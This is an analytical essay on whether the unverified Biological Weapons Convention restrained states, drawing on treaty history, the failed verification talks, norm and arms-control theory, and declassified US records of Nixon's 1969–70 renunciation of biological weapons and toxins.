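# Whether the Unverified Ban on Biological Weapons Restrained States

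## The ban, its missing inspections and the two explanations for restraint

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty that bans weapons made from germs or toxins (poisons from living things). It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975 as the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) for governments that have not joined, lists 189 states parties, which are states legally bound by ratification or accession. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

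The BWC has no agreed procedures, such as mandatory declarations and inspections, for verifying that parties keep the treaty. Yet as far as outsiders can tell, only a small minority of states have tried to build biological weapons since 1975. Some scholars credit the ban. Others think that most states gave up weapons they had little use for, and that the few that wanted them went ahead anyway. Which explanation is right affects whether a ban without verification is worth having.

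### What the Geneva Protocol had already banned

The rule against using disease in war is almost fifty years older than the BWC. The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, banned the use in war of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, the conference that produced the protocol had met to discuss the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting gas for war, France suggested a protocol against using it, and Poland then proposed adding bacteriological methods.

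The Protocol's operative clause, which *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) reprints, commits the parties only "as between themselves", so a party remained free to use biological weapons against a state outside the agreement. Many governments also attached reservations when they ratified, typically keeping the right to retaliate in kind. The Protocol covered only use, so a state could research, build and stockpile biological weapons without breaking it, and several did. As NTI points out, it was a rule of warfare rather than an arms control agreement, and so had no verification provisions. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, when President Ford signed the instruments for both the Protocol and the BWC on 22 January.

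### What the Convention added

The BWC extended the ban on using biological weapons to possessing them. Under Article I, parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as prophylaxis (preventing disease) and protection. The same undertaking covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

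The definition turns on purpose. There is no list of forbidden organisms and no limit in grams or litres, and the ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. The price is that there is no bright line. Much of biology is dual use, with both peaceful and military applications, and a freezer of dangerous bacteria that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory is unlawful in an offensive program, meaning state work aimed at making biological weapons. An inspector who found the freezer would still have to work out what its owners meant to do with it. (Use is missing from Article I's list of verbs. UNODA describes the treaty as one that "effectively prohibits" use, the idea being that a state cannot use what it may not possess.)

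The remaining duties are short. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025), a UN background paper named after the treaty, summarises them:

- Article II: destroy existing weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes (the deadline was nine months after entry into force).
- Article III: do not transfer them, or help anyone else to make or acquire them.
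- Article IV: take the national measures needed to prevent such activities at home.
- Article V: consult other parties, directly or through the UN, when problems arise.
- Article VI: take suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, and cooperate with any investigation it opens.

No outside body checks whether states comply with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The only check on US compliance was internal. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to the President that they had been in full compliance as of 26 December 1975, nine months after the treaty took effect. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Its complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", but the treaty gives it no means of collecting any. The Security Council can then investigate, but each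 of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. All five are parties to the BWC, so this process is weakest against the states with the largest military establishments.

### Why the negotiators did without inspections

Britain started the process in 1969 with a draft treaty on biological weapons alone, separating them from chemical weapons, which armies valued more and which looked harder to ban. British officials held that ordinary verification was impossible because a small laboratory could make a militarily significant amount of an agent and would look like any other laboratory. Governments therefore had to weigh the risk of undetected cheating against the risk of having no treaty. Britain did propose that the UN investigate alleged *use*, which leaves victims and samples behind, but negotiators later dropped that provision.

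Both superpowers had reasons to accept a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its territory for years. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, so the country would give up nothing more by joining, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and the two governments submitted identical drafts that included no inspections.

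The BWC is *unverified*, meaning that it has no procedure for checking compliance. The British believed that it was also *unverifiable*, meaning that nobody could check compliance reliably even if all parties agreed to try. Diplomats have argued about that ever since.

### The attempts to add verification

Parties took a modest step in 1986, when they agreed to exchange information every year on high-security laboratories, biodefence work, unusual outbreaks of disease and similar matters. Later versions of the forms also cover past offensive programs. Governments report on themselves, and many submit nothing. The BWC Implementation Support Unit reports a record of 113 submissions, so more than a third of the parties submitted nothing even in the best year to that point.

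The 1991 Gulf War prompted the push for something stronger by making Iraq's biological program an international concern. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) traces the talks that followed, in which Borrie and Lennane took part as diplomats for New Zealand and Australia respectively. The parties first set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to study the technical side of verification. In September 1993 it reported on 21 possible measures and concluded that combinations of them would help strengthen the treaty, but that some of the technology was not yet good enough. That differed considerably from the British view of 1969, though it fell well short of a finding that inspectors would catch a careful cheat.

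Negotiations on a legally binding protocol ran for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The draft covered much more than inspections, including definitions, information exchange and scientific cooperation, and its last version still had more than a thousand pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. The chair, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text in 2001. The United States rejected it that summer, arguing that it would be ineffective, and the talks collapsed.

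Revill and colleagues give further reasons for the American refusal. Washington wanted to protect secrets about its biodefence work, and American pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial information. Other major powers shared some of these worries, and most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification" in the talks. The failure of 2001 therefore shows that several capable states thought the assurance did not justify the intrusion, not that checking is impossible.

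The subject stayed off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, with a mandate that covers compliance, verification and possible legally binding measures. It works by consensus and is to report to a review conference due in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, covers the group's August 2026 meeting, where delegates marked draft text green if they had formally agreed to it and yellow if they had agreed to it in informal talks. On the first day some delegates refused in public to agree formally to yellow passages, and the chair, "really disappointed", ended the day's meeting early. By the end of the month 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow.

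That figure overstates the progress, because agreement on individual paragraphs lapses unless the whole report is adopted. The unresolved points included trade restrictions, the role of consensus and whether any verification arrangement could be legally binding (a phrase the United States had questioned). Even full agreement would not produce inspectors, since the draft provides only for another open-ended group to discuss verification. According to a United Nations transcript, the facilitator of that passage told delegates that the wording avoided prescribing too much of what experts should talk about. The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

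For its first half-century, then, the BWC has run without checks, and whatever it did to state behaviour it did by other means.

### Two explanations for restraint

One explanation is that the treaty worked as a norm, a shared standard of what states ought to do that is visible in what they say, justify and hide as well as in what they do. Some who hold this view call it a taboo, a norm so strong that people find a breach abhorrent and never consider it. UNODA credits the BWC with having established "a strong norm" against using these weapons. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, concedes that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification, but observes that biological weapons never spread in the way many commentators had feared, and gives the BWC "a major part" in that. On this account, a ban can restrain states without inspectors because a government that wants the weapon has to hide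 a shameful program, which it can't fund openly, include in public doctrine or easily recruit scientists for.

These statements express a belief more than they test it. UNODA's guide is meant to persuade governments to join the treaty, and Guthrie mentions the treaty's part in the outcome as background in a report on diplomacy. Neither sets out what states would have done without the treaty.

The other explanation is that biological weapons had little military utility, meaning that they added little to a state's power to fight, deter or coerce compared with the alternatives it had. They work slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the army that uses them. A nuclear power has a far better deterrent, and a poorer state could turn to chemical weapons, whose effects commanders understood. If most governments reasoned like this, they had already decided against biological weapons before the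 BWC, or would have done so without it. Nixon renounced the weapons more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet Union, which did want them, signed the treaty and then expanded its program.

The two explanations can both be partly true, and they can reinforce each other. A weapon is easier to call abhorrent when no general is asking for it. A weapon that few states develop also stays crude, so the ban may explain some of the low utility of biological weapons today.

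### Four questions that often run together

"Did the treaty work?" contains at least four separate questions:

1. Did the BWC create a norm, or write down an old one?
2. Did it restrain the use of biological weapons?
3. Did it restrain possession?
4. Did it restrain the states that broke it?

The 1925 Geneva Protocol is evidence that the taboo on using biological weapons predates 1972. Its preamble, in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, describes gas warfare as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world", and the parties extended the prohibition on use to bacteria in the same document. The 1972 convention added a general legal duty not to own the weapons, and the claim that it invented a norm is strongest for that duty.

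The same dates limit how much of the non-use of biological weapons can be attributed to the BWC. States rarely used these weapons before 1972, even though several held stocks (Japan's attacks in China in the 1930s and 1940s are the main exception). If non-use was already usual, its continuation after 1975 is weak evidence that the new treaty restrained states, though the older Protocol may deserve some of the credit.

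Possession is the harder test because the law did not prohibit it before the BWC. Pursuit is an organised effort to obtain a weapon, while possession is a decision to produce and stockpile it, or evidence of doing so. The distinction matters because a ban might stop governments from building an arsenal even if it fails to stop them from exploring the weapon.

The ban did not prevent violators' programs, but it may still have affected them. The need for secrecy may have made the work slower, smaller or less useful to the armed forces, and the only way to find out is to examine the programs themselves.

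### Why low numbers fit both explanations

The standard for all four questions is constraint, meaning a change in behaviour that would not have happened without the ban. Conduct that merely agrees with the rule is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred states could build biological weapons and five do. It may be that only those five ever wanted them and the treaty stopped nobody, or that twenty-five wanted them and the treaty held back twenty. Counting arsenals gives five in both cases, because states that were tempted but refrained have none.

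Membership figures are no better as a guide to whether the ban restrained states. Treaties tend to attract states that would have complied anyway, an effect called screening, and the BWC is very cheap to join. UNODA estimates the assessed contribution at $21 for Djibouti and $11,922 for Israel. Because the treaty has no inspections, even a state that meant to cheat could sign at little risk. The count of programs is also doubtful, since without verification it covers only those that somebody exposed, admitted or suspected. A stronger norm might lower the count by leading states to hide their programs more carefully.

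Telling the two explanations apart takes evidence of motive and timing. Private government records are better evidence of motive than speeches. The treaty constrained a state if officials who wanted the weapon dropped it because of the treaty, but not if they complained about wind and shelf life and brought in lawyers only afterwards. Field trials help show whether the weapons were as poor as the utility account requires. Dates also matter, because the treaty cannot have ended a program that closed before 1972, when it did not yet exist, although an expected treaty or the older norm might have contributed.

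The covert programs are evidence against both explanations. A great power that signed the ban and built the weapons anyway is the clearest evidence that the treaty could not stop a determined government. Such a government evidently did not think the weapons were useless, which weakens the rival explanation that states held back because they were. How other states treated violators once they were caught helps show whether breaking the norm had consequences. Chemical weapons, which some governments valued more, have had an inspected ban since 1997, and their record gives a rough idea of how much the lack of inspections for biological weapons mattered.

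## Theory: how a ban without inspections could change what states do

A government that thinks about breaking a ban in secret has something to gain and several things to lose, and inspectors affect only some of them. A simple condition helps to keep track. A state complies if

B < pC + N

where

- B is what the state would gain from a secret program,
- p is the chance that somebody exposes it,
- C is what exposure would cost the state, and
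- N is what the program costs even if nobody ever finds out, because the government has to get round its own laws, overrule officials who object and do the work in secret.

The condition is an explanatory device that shows which quantities a ban without inspections could change, and for whom. Nobody has measured these quantities, the values used here are invented, and cabinets rarely reason this systematically.

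Suppose that before the treaty the chance of exposure, p, is 0.25, the loss from exposure, C, is 2, and N is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1. It is above zero because of the Geneva Protocol and an older revulsion against poison and disease. When the treaty takes effect, p stays at 0.25 because there are no inspectors. But a program is now illegal, which raises C to 8 and N to 2, so the right-hand side becomes 0.25 × 8 + 2 = 4.

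The treaty changes the conduct only of states whose B lies between 1 and 4. A state with a B of 0.5 would have abstained anyway, and a state with a B of 6 still cheats, although its net gain falls from 5 to 2. Much of the dispute between the norm and utility explanations is about how many states fall between 1 and 4. If biological weapons were nearly useless, B was below 1 for almost every state, and few were in that range. If many governments were tempted, raising the threshold from 1 to 4 changed what many of them did.

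A ban can also change B, the benefit of having the weapon. A secret arsenal can't deter an enemy, so a ban that drives programs underground removes deterrence as a reason for having one. But if a ban persuades every other state to disarm, being the only state with the weapon may be worth more.

### What norm theory adds

Norm theory offers reasons why C and N might rise without inspections. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the usual starting point, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) observe that people recognise a breach of a norm because it brings disapproval or stigma. Norms also lead governments to justify their actions, and researchers can study those justifications. For example, the United States showed that it recognised an emerging norm against land mines when it explained why it felt compelled to keep using them in South Korea, since without such a norm it would have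 had no need to explain.

The United States kept its landmines despite the norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately treat whether a norm exists and whether it changes behaviour as separate questions, and the same caution applies to biological weapons. Fifty years of governments denouncing these weapons is good evidence that a norm exists, but much weaker evidence that it restrained any state.

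Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms go through three stages, which they call emergence, cascade and internalisation. At first, campaigners argue for the new standard, and domestic politics largely decides which states adopt it. Once a critical mass of states agrees, the norm passes a tipping point and agreement spreads widely. In the last stage, people take the standard for granted, and complying with it provokes no reaction. A cascade would raise C, because more governments would be ready to condemn a violator. Internalisation would raise N, and in the extreme case officials would never work out B. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) disputes the last stage, arguing that norms stay contested even when they have formal validity and wide social recognition, which would mean that no norm is permanently safe.

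The best-known studies of weapons taboos concern chemical and nuclear weapons, and *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (McCauley and Payne, 2010) draws on two of them. Richard Price described a tradition among states that forbids the use of chemical weapons and treats it as abnormal. Nina Tannenwald argued that a similar prohibition is essential to explaining why nuclear weapons have remained unused. Both prohibitions apply to use, and the nuclear taboo has coexisted with thousands of warheads. Tannenwald observed that banning the use of nuclear weapons is easier than banning the weapons. The BWC needs a norm that restrains weapons work in the laboratory, long before anyone orders an attack.

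Michelle Bentley of Royal Holloway, University of London, argues that biological weapons have such a taboo, one that covers possession as well as use. Her essay appears in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection Nathan Paxton edited for NTI. She says the taboo combines disgust at disease, stigma, and a habit of treating the weapons as a uniquely important threat. Some analysts see military value in biological weapons, and she argues that if their lack of utility is even questionable, something else must explain why states have not used them.

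Disagreement among analysts about whether biological weapons were poor weapons doesn't rule out the utility explanation, because governments could still have believed they were. Fear of retaliation could also explain the restraint. Bentley also points out that states go to great lengths to hide these programs. This fits a taboo, but a government that felt no disgust and only feared sanctions would hide its program too.

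### How a norm could raise each cost

Without inspectors, the exposure of a secret program depends largely on foreign intelligence and on insiders who talk. A norm against biological weapons could make insiders more likely to talk. The American program employed about 3,000 people at its height in 1969, according to McCauley and Payne. If each person in a secret program of that size had a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of telling the outside world, the program would have about a 26 per cent chance of exposure in any one year and a 95 per cent chance over ten years. With 50 people, the ten-year chance would be about 5 per cent, rising to only about 10 per cent if a stronger norm made each of them twice as likely to talk.

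So whistleblowing should threaten large programs much more than small ones. But the arithmetic overstates the threat, because it assumes that people decide independently, that each knows enough to be worth hearing, and that outsiders believe them. Secret programs divide up the work partly so that few people know enough.

The cost of exposure, C, depends on what other governments do. A treaty makes it easier for them to act together, because they can condemn the violator for breaking a rule it accepted. But they may not condemn all violators equally. McCauley and Payne quote John Bolton, then a senior American arms control official, as saying that the United States had not publicly named every country it believed had a covert program, and had spoken to several of them privately. C is therefore lower for a state with powerful friends, because a government has less to fear from a private complaint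 than from sanctions.

N is the route that depends least on outsiders. Article IV of the BWC requires parties to prohibit the weapons at home. Once a government has done this, a minister who wants a program needs officers, lawyers and budget officials to break the law, and any of them may refuse or delay. Finnemore and Sikkink note that international norms always work through domestic structures, and that people in a minority at home often use an international norm to strengthen their case. An official who already thinks germ weapons are a waste of money can add that they are illegal. This presumably works best where officials can object without going to prison, so N is likely to be lowest in some of the states that worry other governments most. Domestic controls are also patchy. Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states in 2004 to adopt controls against the spread of nuclear,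 chemical and biological weapons, but only 54 had reported on their efforts by the first deadline.

Scientists can refuse as well, and their refusal matters more if the skills are scarce. In Paxton's collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues that they are scarce, and that the main barrier to making biological weapons is hands-on experience that people can't get from documents. The Soviet laboratory Vector took five years to reproduce another Soviet laboratory's work, even with scientists from that laboratory there to train Vector's staff.

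She also explains why secrecy slows weapons programs. Knowledge of this kind passes between people who work together, and a covert program keeps them apart. Teams don't learn what other teams have found, managers spot problems late, and projects stall. If she is right, a ban makes programs less productive by forcing them to hide, even if no one catches them. But some of the difficulty would exist without a ban. By her account, scientists in the American program, which was legal throughout, needed about twenty years to learn to work with its agents. Only the extra delay caused by hiding can be credited to the treaty, and perhaps not all of that, since armies keep lawful weapons projects secret too.

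Inspections would hinder violators in a way that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, can't. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even poor inspections disrupt a violator, who has to stop work, move it or destroy material whenever inspectors might come, and may lose knowledge each time. On this view, inspecting biology would provide much of its benefit even if, as critics usually object, a careful violator would pass.

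### Why the chance of exposure is hard to raise

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited many of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain which ones. They argue that any arms control agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that it exposes other secrets. In their account, two features of a technology determine how hard it is to do both.

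Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on physical appearance, whether weapons and civilian products require different development work, how states deploy them, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. The less distinguishable the technology, the closer inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspection riskier for the host, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many other weapons or valuable commercial processes.

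| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles from the 1970s) | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear material) |
| Many uses | States can rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspections (warships) | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them (anti-satellite weapons, modern biotechnology) |

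Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so an observer can't easily tell a peaceful program from a military one. But nuclear plants are expensive, isolated and have few other uses. An inspector who sees an entire plant learns almost nothing about the host country's tanks or aircraft, and governments have accepted inspections under those conditions.

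By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both the armed forces and private companies were coming to depend on space. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It also said that the disclosures needed for verification could create "an unacceptable risk".

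Biology has both problems. Much of it is dual use, and this low distinguishability keeps p low. It is also highly integrated into an enormous industry, which makes p hard to raise. A ban on biological weapons therefore falls in the dead zone and has to work mostly through C and N.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. Five of them spent at least part of their history in the dead zone, where arms control failed with only one exception by their count, the BWC. They treat even this exception as support for the theory, since the treaty had serious verification problems. That is a fair reading if the question is why the BWC has no inspectors. But Volpe, writing alone in Paxton's collection, says that the lack of a verification regime makes the treaty ineffective as an arms control institution. This assumes that a ban can't restrain states without verification, which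 is the question at issue. The theory predicts what kinds of agreement states can reach, but it predicts little about how they behave under an agreement they can't check.

The study's dates are also a problem. It places biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But Volpe writes in his own essay that biotechnology's range of uses grew rapidly in 1973, after new techniques for modifying genes arrived and after the BWC had opened for signature. He maintains that the drafters could already see biotechnology spreading through science and commerce. Even so, the commercial obstacle to inspections was probably smaller in 1971 than when the verification talks collapsed in 2001, and Soviet resistance to foreign inspectors explains more of the treaty's original lack of inspections.

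### How an unchecked ban could fail or backfire

The condition shows how screening could make a ban look better than it is. Suppose that the higher costs fall only on members. A state with a B of 0.5 gives up nothing by joining. A state with a B of 2 can stay outside, where its costs are 1, and come out ahead by 1. If it joins and complies it gets nothing from the weapon. Unless membership brings some other benefit, the states that the treaty could restrain are the ones with a reason to stay away. (A determined cheat might still join for cover.)

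The ban could still restrain states in two ways. The stigma might also fall on states outside the treaty, so they would gain little by staying out. Or a state might join while it has no interest in the weapon and still be bound when a new government or a hostile neighbour creates that interest. The historical record is ambiguous. The introduction to Paxton's collection cites a survey which found that 23 states had, or probably had, a biological weapons program at some point since 1915, and adds that most had abandoned theirs by the time they joined the BWC. This pattern is consistent with screening, in which the treaty attracts states that have already given up the weapon for other reasons, but also with some states closing their programs in order to join. Statistical studies of other treaties try to separate these effects.

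A ban can also fail because states fear that others are cheating. A state with a B of 3 complies when the threshold is 4. If it comes to suspect a rival, its B may rise to 5, and if the rival notices, the rival's B rises too. Something like this happened in the Second World War. McCauley and Payne write that Britain and the United States began programs, despite a long-standing norm against poison and disease, because they feared that Germany and Japan were developing biological weapons. The programs broke no treaty, since the Geneva Protocol did not ban possession, but they suggest that fear can quickly outweigh distaste for such weapons.

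An unverified treaty does little to calm such fears, because an innocent state has no accepted way to prove its innocence. Paxton gives the example of botulinum toxin, a poison that American companies make in quantity for medical and cosmetic use. How a foreign government interprets this probably depends on what it already believes about the United States. He suggests that American observers view production in Iran with suspicion for the same reason.

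Defensive research could bring several states close to having a biological weapon, even if none of them intends to break the treaty. Kelle (2014), in *Prohibiting Chemical and Biological Weapons*, counts the permission for protective work among the principles on which the ban rests. The permission is sensible, but some of that work involves studying what an attacker might do, usually in secret. Other states may mistake it for an offensive program and expand their own defences, which then look threatening too.

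### Whether a taboo on use is dangerous

McCauley and Payne use these worries to argue against relying on the taboo. They begin with Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in 1961 that arms control should serve the same ends as military strategy, above all making war less likely. Since governments can never be sure of one another's intentions, arms control should focus on capabilities, especially weapons that tempt an opponent to strike first.

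By that standard, they argue, the ban on biological weapons has developed in the wrong direction. Efforts to limit capabilities stalled when the verification talks collapsed in 2001, while the prohibition on use grew stronger as governments withdrew the reservations to the Geneva Protocol that had let them retaliate in kind. States can therefore keep suspicious capabilities that everyone agrees it would be monstrous to use. Deterrence is a weak safeguard, because a biological attack may be hard to trace and so hard to punish. Because the weapons are abhorrent, other states also fear them more and are more willing to attack a suspected owner first. They wrote in the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and its allies had justified partly by the danger of such weapons. They want to keep the taboo and add inspections, and expect that even a system costing billions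 of dollars would be cheap compared with a preventive war.

This is an incomplete description of the law, since the BWC bans possession outright. McCauley and Payne know that, but they object that nobody can tell whether states obey. The claim about war is harder to support. Iraq was also suspected of seeking nuclear and chemical weapons, so the case is weak evidence about a biological taboo in particular. UN inspectors were also working in Iraq until days before the invasion, which suggests that verification doesn't remove the danger of war when a government no longer believes the results.

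McCauley and Payne's advice also conflicts with that of Vaynman and Volpe, who recommend that for technologies in the dead zone, in which they include AI, states focus less on limiting capabilities and more on managing behaviour, because they can observe its effects. This is close to the arrangement that McCauley and Payne consider dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done, but think the risk may be tolerable where inspections are not feasible. That may be true of a missile test that creates debris in space, but with a contagious disease the first violation could be a catastrophe.

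In *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (War on the Rocks, 2023), Bentley responds to the charge that the taboo is "potentially dangerous", though she does not name McCauley and Payne. She argues that the taboo shapes policy and has survived serious violations. When Moscow admitted in the early 1990s that it had run a huge illegal program, other states did not abandon the ban. The United States did not restart the program it had renounced in 1969, and by her account the revelation brought more condemnation of biological warfare and strengthened the taboo.

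This is a reasonable answer to the fear that one exposed violation will set off a race, but it doesn't address preventive war, which was McCauley and Payne's main concern. The case is also an easy test of the taboo, because by the time of the admission the Soviet Union had collapsed or was about to, and the United States had a large nuclear arsenal and little reason to want germ weapons back. A harder test would be a government that wanted the weapon, learned that a dangerous rival had it, and still held off because of the ban.

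## Government records on why states gave up biological weapons

The United States had a working biological arsenal in 1969 and chose to destroy it. It has since declassified much of the paperwork, so historians can compare what officials told the public with what they told each other. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints many of the options papers, memoranda and minutes. They date from more than two years before the BWC opened for signature, when the United States had not yet ratified the Geneva Protocol.

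### How the American review began

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate study of chemical and biological weapons. Laird did so because he expected growing criticism of the programs, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. The war in Vietnam was at its height, and American forces there were using herbicides and tear gas. Kissinger agreed and ordered the study on 28 May.

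The U.S. government had little settled policy to defend. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* records the staff's conclusion that the government had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. (The National Security Council is the president's main forum for foreign and military decisions.) Nixon later said that nobody had reviewed the subject in over 15 years.

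Scientists also argued for giving up biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, in the early 1960s. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, recount that he asked why the United States made anthrax there, and his guide replied that it was much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, since a country that could afford nuclear weapons had no interest in showing others a cheap way to kill. He knew Kissinger from Harvard and sent him papers on the subject. In the summer of 1969, the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended renouncing all offensive biological warfare and destroying the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the recommendation in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October.

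### The arguments put to Nixon

The departments finished their options paper on 10 November. Their arguments for keeping lethal biological weapons were that the weapons might deter others from using them, that the United States could not rebuild the capability quickly enough in a crisis, and that keeping it cost little. Their arguments against were that nobody could be certain how large an area an attack would affect, that the United States did not seem to need the weapons to deter a biological attack, and that having them limited its freedom in arms control.

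The paper treated incapacitating weapons, which are meant to make people ill without killing them, as a separate question. It said they could help prepare an amphibious landing and might sometimes be "more humane than conventional weapons". But it also said they were unlikely to deter anyone, and that most nations, including most American allies, would probably regard using them first as illegal.

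Kissinger gave Nixon four choices: a full arsenal, incapacitating weapons only, research for both offence and defence, or research for defence only. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) supported the last option, and Kissinger recommended it. One argument he relayed was that American nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic biological attack.

At the National Security Council meeting on 18 November, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the stockpile and the option of producing more. He said that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, and that the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, would take two to three years to reactivate if it closed. Yet he also said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional or nuclear force, which left little use for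 the biological weapons. DuBridge pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to appear and retaliation another two. Wheeler then conceded that the Chiefs did not "feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]" and said they would like a minimal defensive research program. Laird later said that biological weapons were not a deterrent.

Time's *Defense*, a report published soon after the decision, said that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument". The minutes suggest that the generals put up less of an argument than this implies.

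Laird also wanted to protect chemical weapons. He told the meeting that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He wanted the government to treat the two separately. Nixon agreed. On 25 November he renounced all methods of biological warfare, confined research to defence and asked for plans to dispose of the stocks. He kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation.

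This contrast is the strongest evidence in the American papers for the utility explanation. The Geneva Protocol covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the same officials considered them on the same afternoon. They thought only chemical weapons would deter an enemy, and they kept those while giving up biological weapons.

### Other motives in the American decision

Officials may also have feared that biological weapons were too effective. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the American program, suggests that planners worried about poorer countries acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, secret trials had convinced the United States that the weapons could kill on a large scale, and Nixon renounced them partly to persuade other countries that such weapons were not worth the effort.

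Meselson had made a version of this argument, so it was in circulation. But the options paper did not include it among the reasons against a lethal capability, and the minutes of 18 November do not record anyone raising it. These omissions aren't conclusive, since officials who meant to mislead other governments had good reason not to write that purpose down. Still, the claim of a deliberate bluff currently rests on inference.

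The evidence for a public relations motive is much stronger. DuBridge had urged Kissinger to publicise any renunciation widely, to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy. At the November meeting Nixon called public relations "very important" and asked for a positive statement that would show "the right leadership". After the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, his predecessor, could not have achieved this. According to Wampler, neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so we cannot learn from them which argument weighed most.

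### The separate decision on toxins

Nixon's statement did not mention toxins. Toxins are made by living things but do not reproduce or spread from person to person, so they could count as either chemical or biological weapons. On 31 December 1969 Kissinger ordered a new study, and on 29 January 1970 he chaired a White House meeting on it. He first asked for the definition of a toxin, and later asked what toxins were good for.

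The answers did not impress him. Gas masks gave reasonably good protection, so toxins would be useful mainly in a first strike against unprepared troops. But Nixon had just renounced the first use of all lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. The stocks were tiny, and the United States had no facilities for making toxins in quantity.

The officials considered three policies. The United States could keep the right to make toxins by any method, keep only the right to make them by chemical synthesis, or give them up altogether. Vincent McRae of the White House science office warned that making toxins from bacteria would look like "getting into biological production by the back door". Kissinger asked whether keeping every option open would undo what Nixon had announced in November.

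Kissinger recommended keeping the right to synthesise toxins. He feared that if the United States gave up one class of chemicals, critics would ask why it kept the others. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to give up all toxin weapons, partly because American interest might encourage other countries to look into them. Nixon initialled Kissinger's memorandum, but someone wrote "Option III", meaning complete renunciation, above the initials. The handwriting is unidentified in the text that Mauroni reprints, but Jonathan Tucker attributes the words to Nixon in his detailed 2002 study of the decision. The formal order of 20 February 1970 renounced toxins however they were made.

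Meselson may have helped persuade Nixon to make this choice, but the policy did not have to come from him, because three agencies had recommended complete renunciation in writing. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, which introduces an interview with Meselson, probably overstates his influence when it says that Nixon made the choice because of him.

The toxin decision is better evidence that a norm restrained the United States than the decision of November 1969 is. The United States had made a public promise, and officials then judged a new weapon partly by whether it would make the promise look false. The United States gave up toxins without a treaty, even though Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs, said that other countries could not tell defensive from offensive toxin research without fairly full inspection. Still, keeping the promise required little sacrifice.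 Kissinger was not convinced that toxins had significant military value, and the decision does not show whether Nixon would have given up a weapon that his generals badly wanted.

### Britain, France and Canada

Wheeler told the November 1969 meeting that the American program was "the only free-world program". If he was right, America's main allies had already ended theirs.

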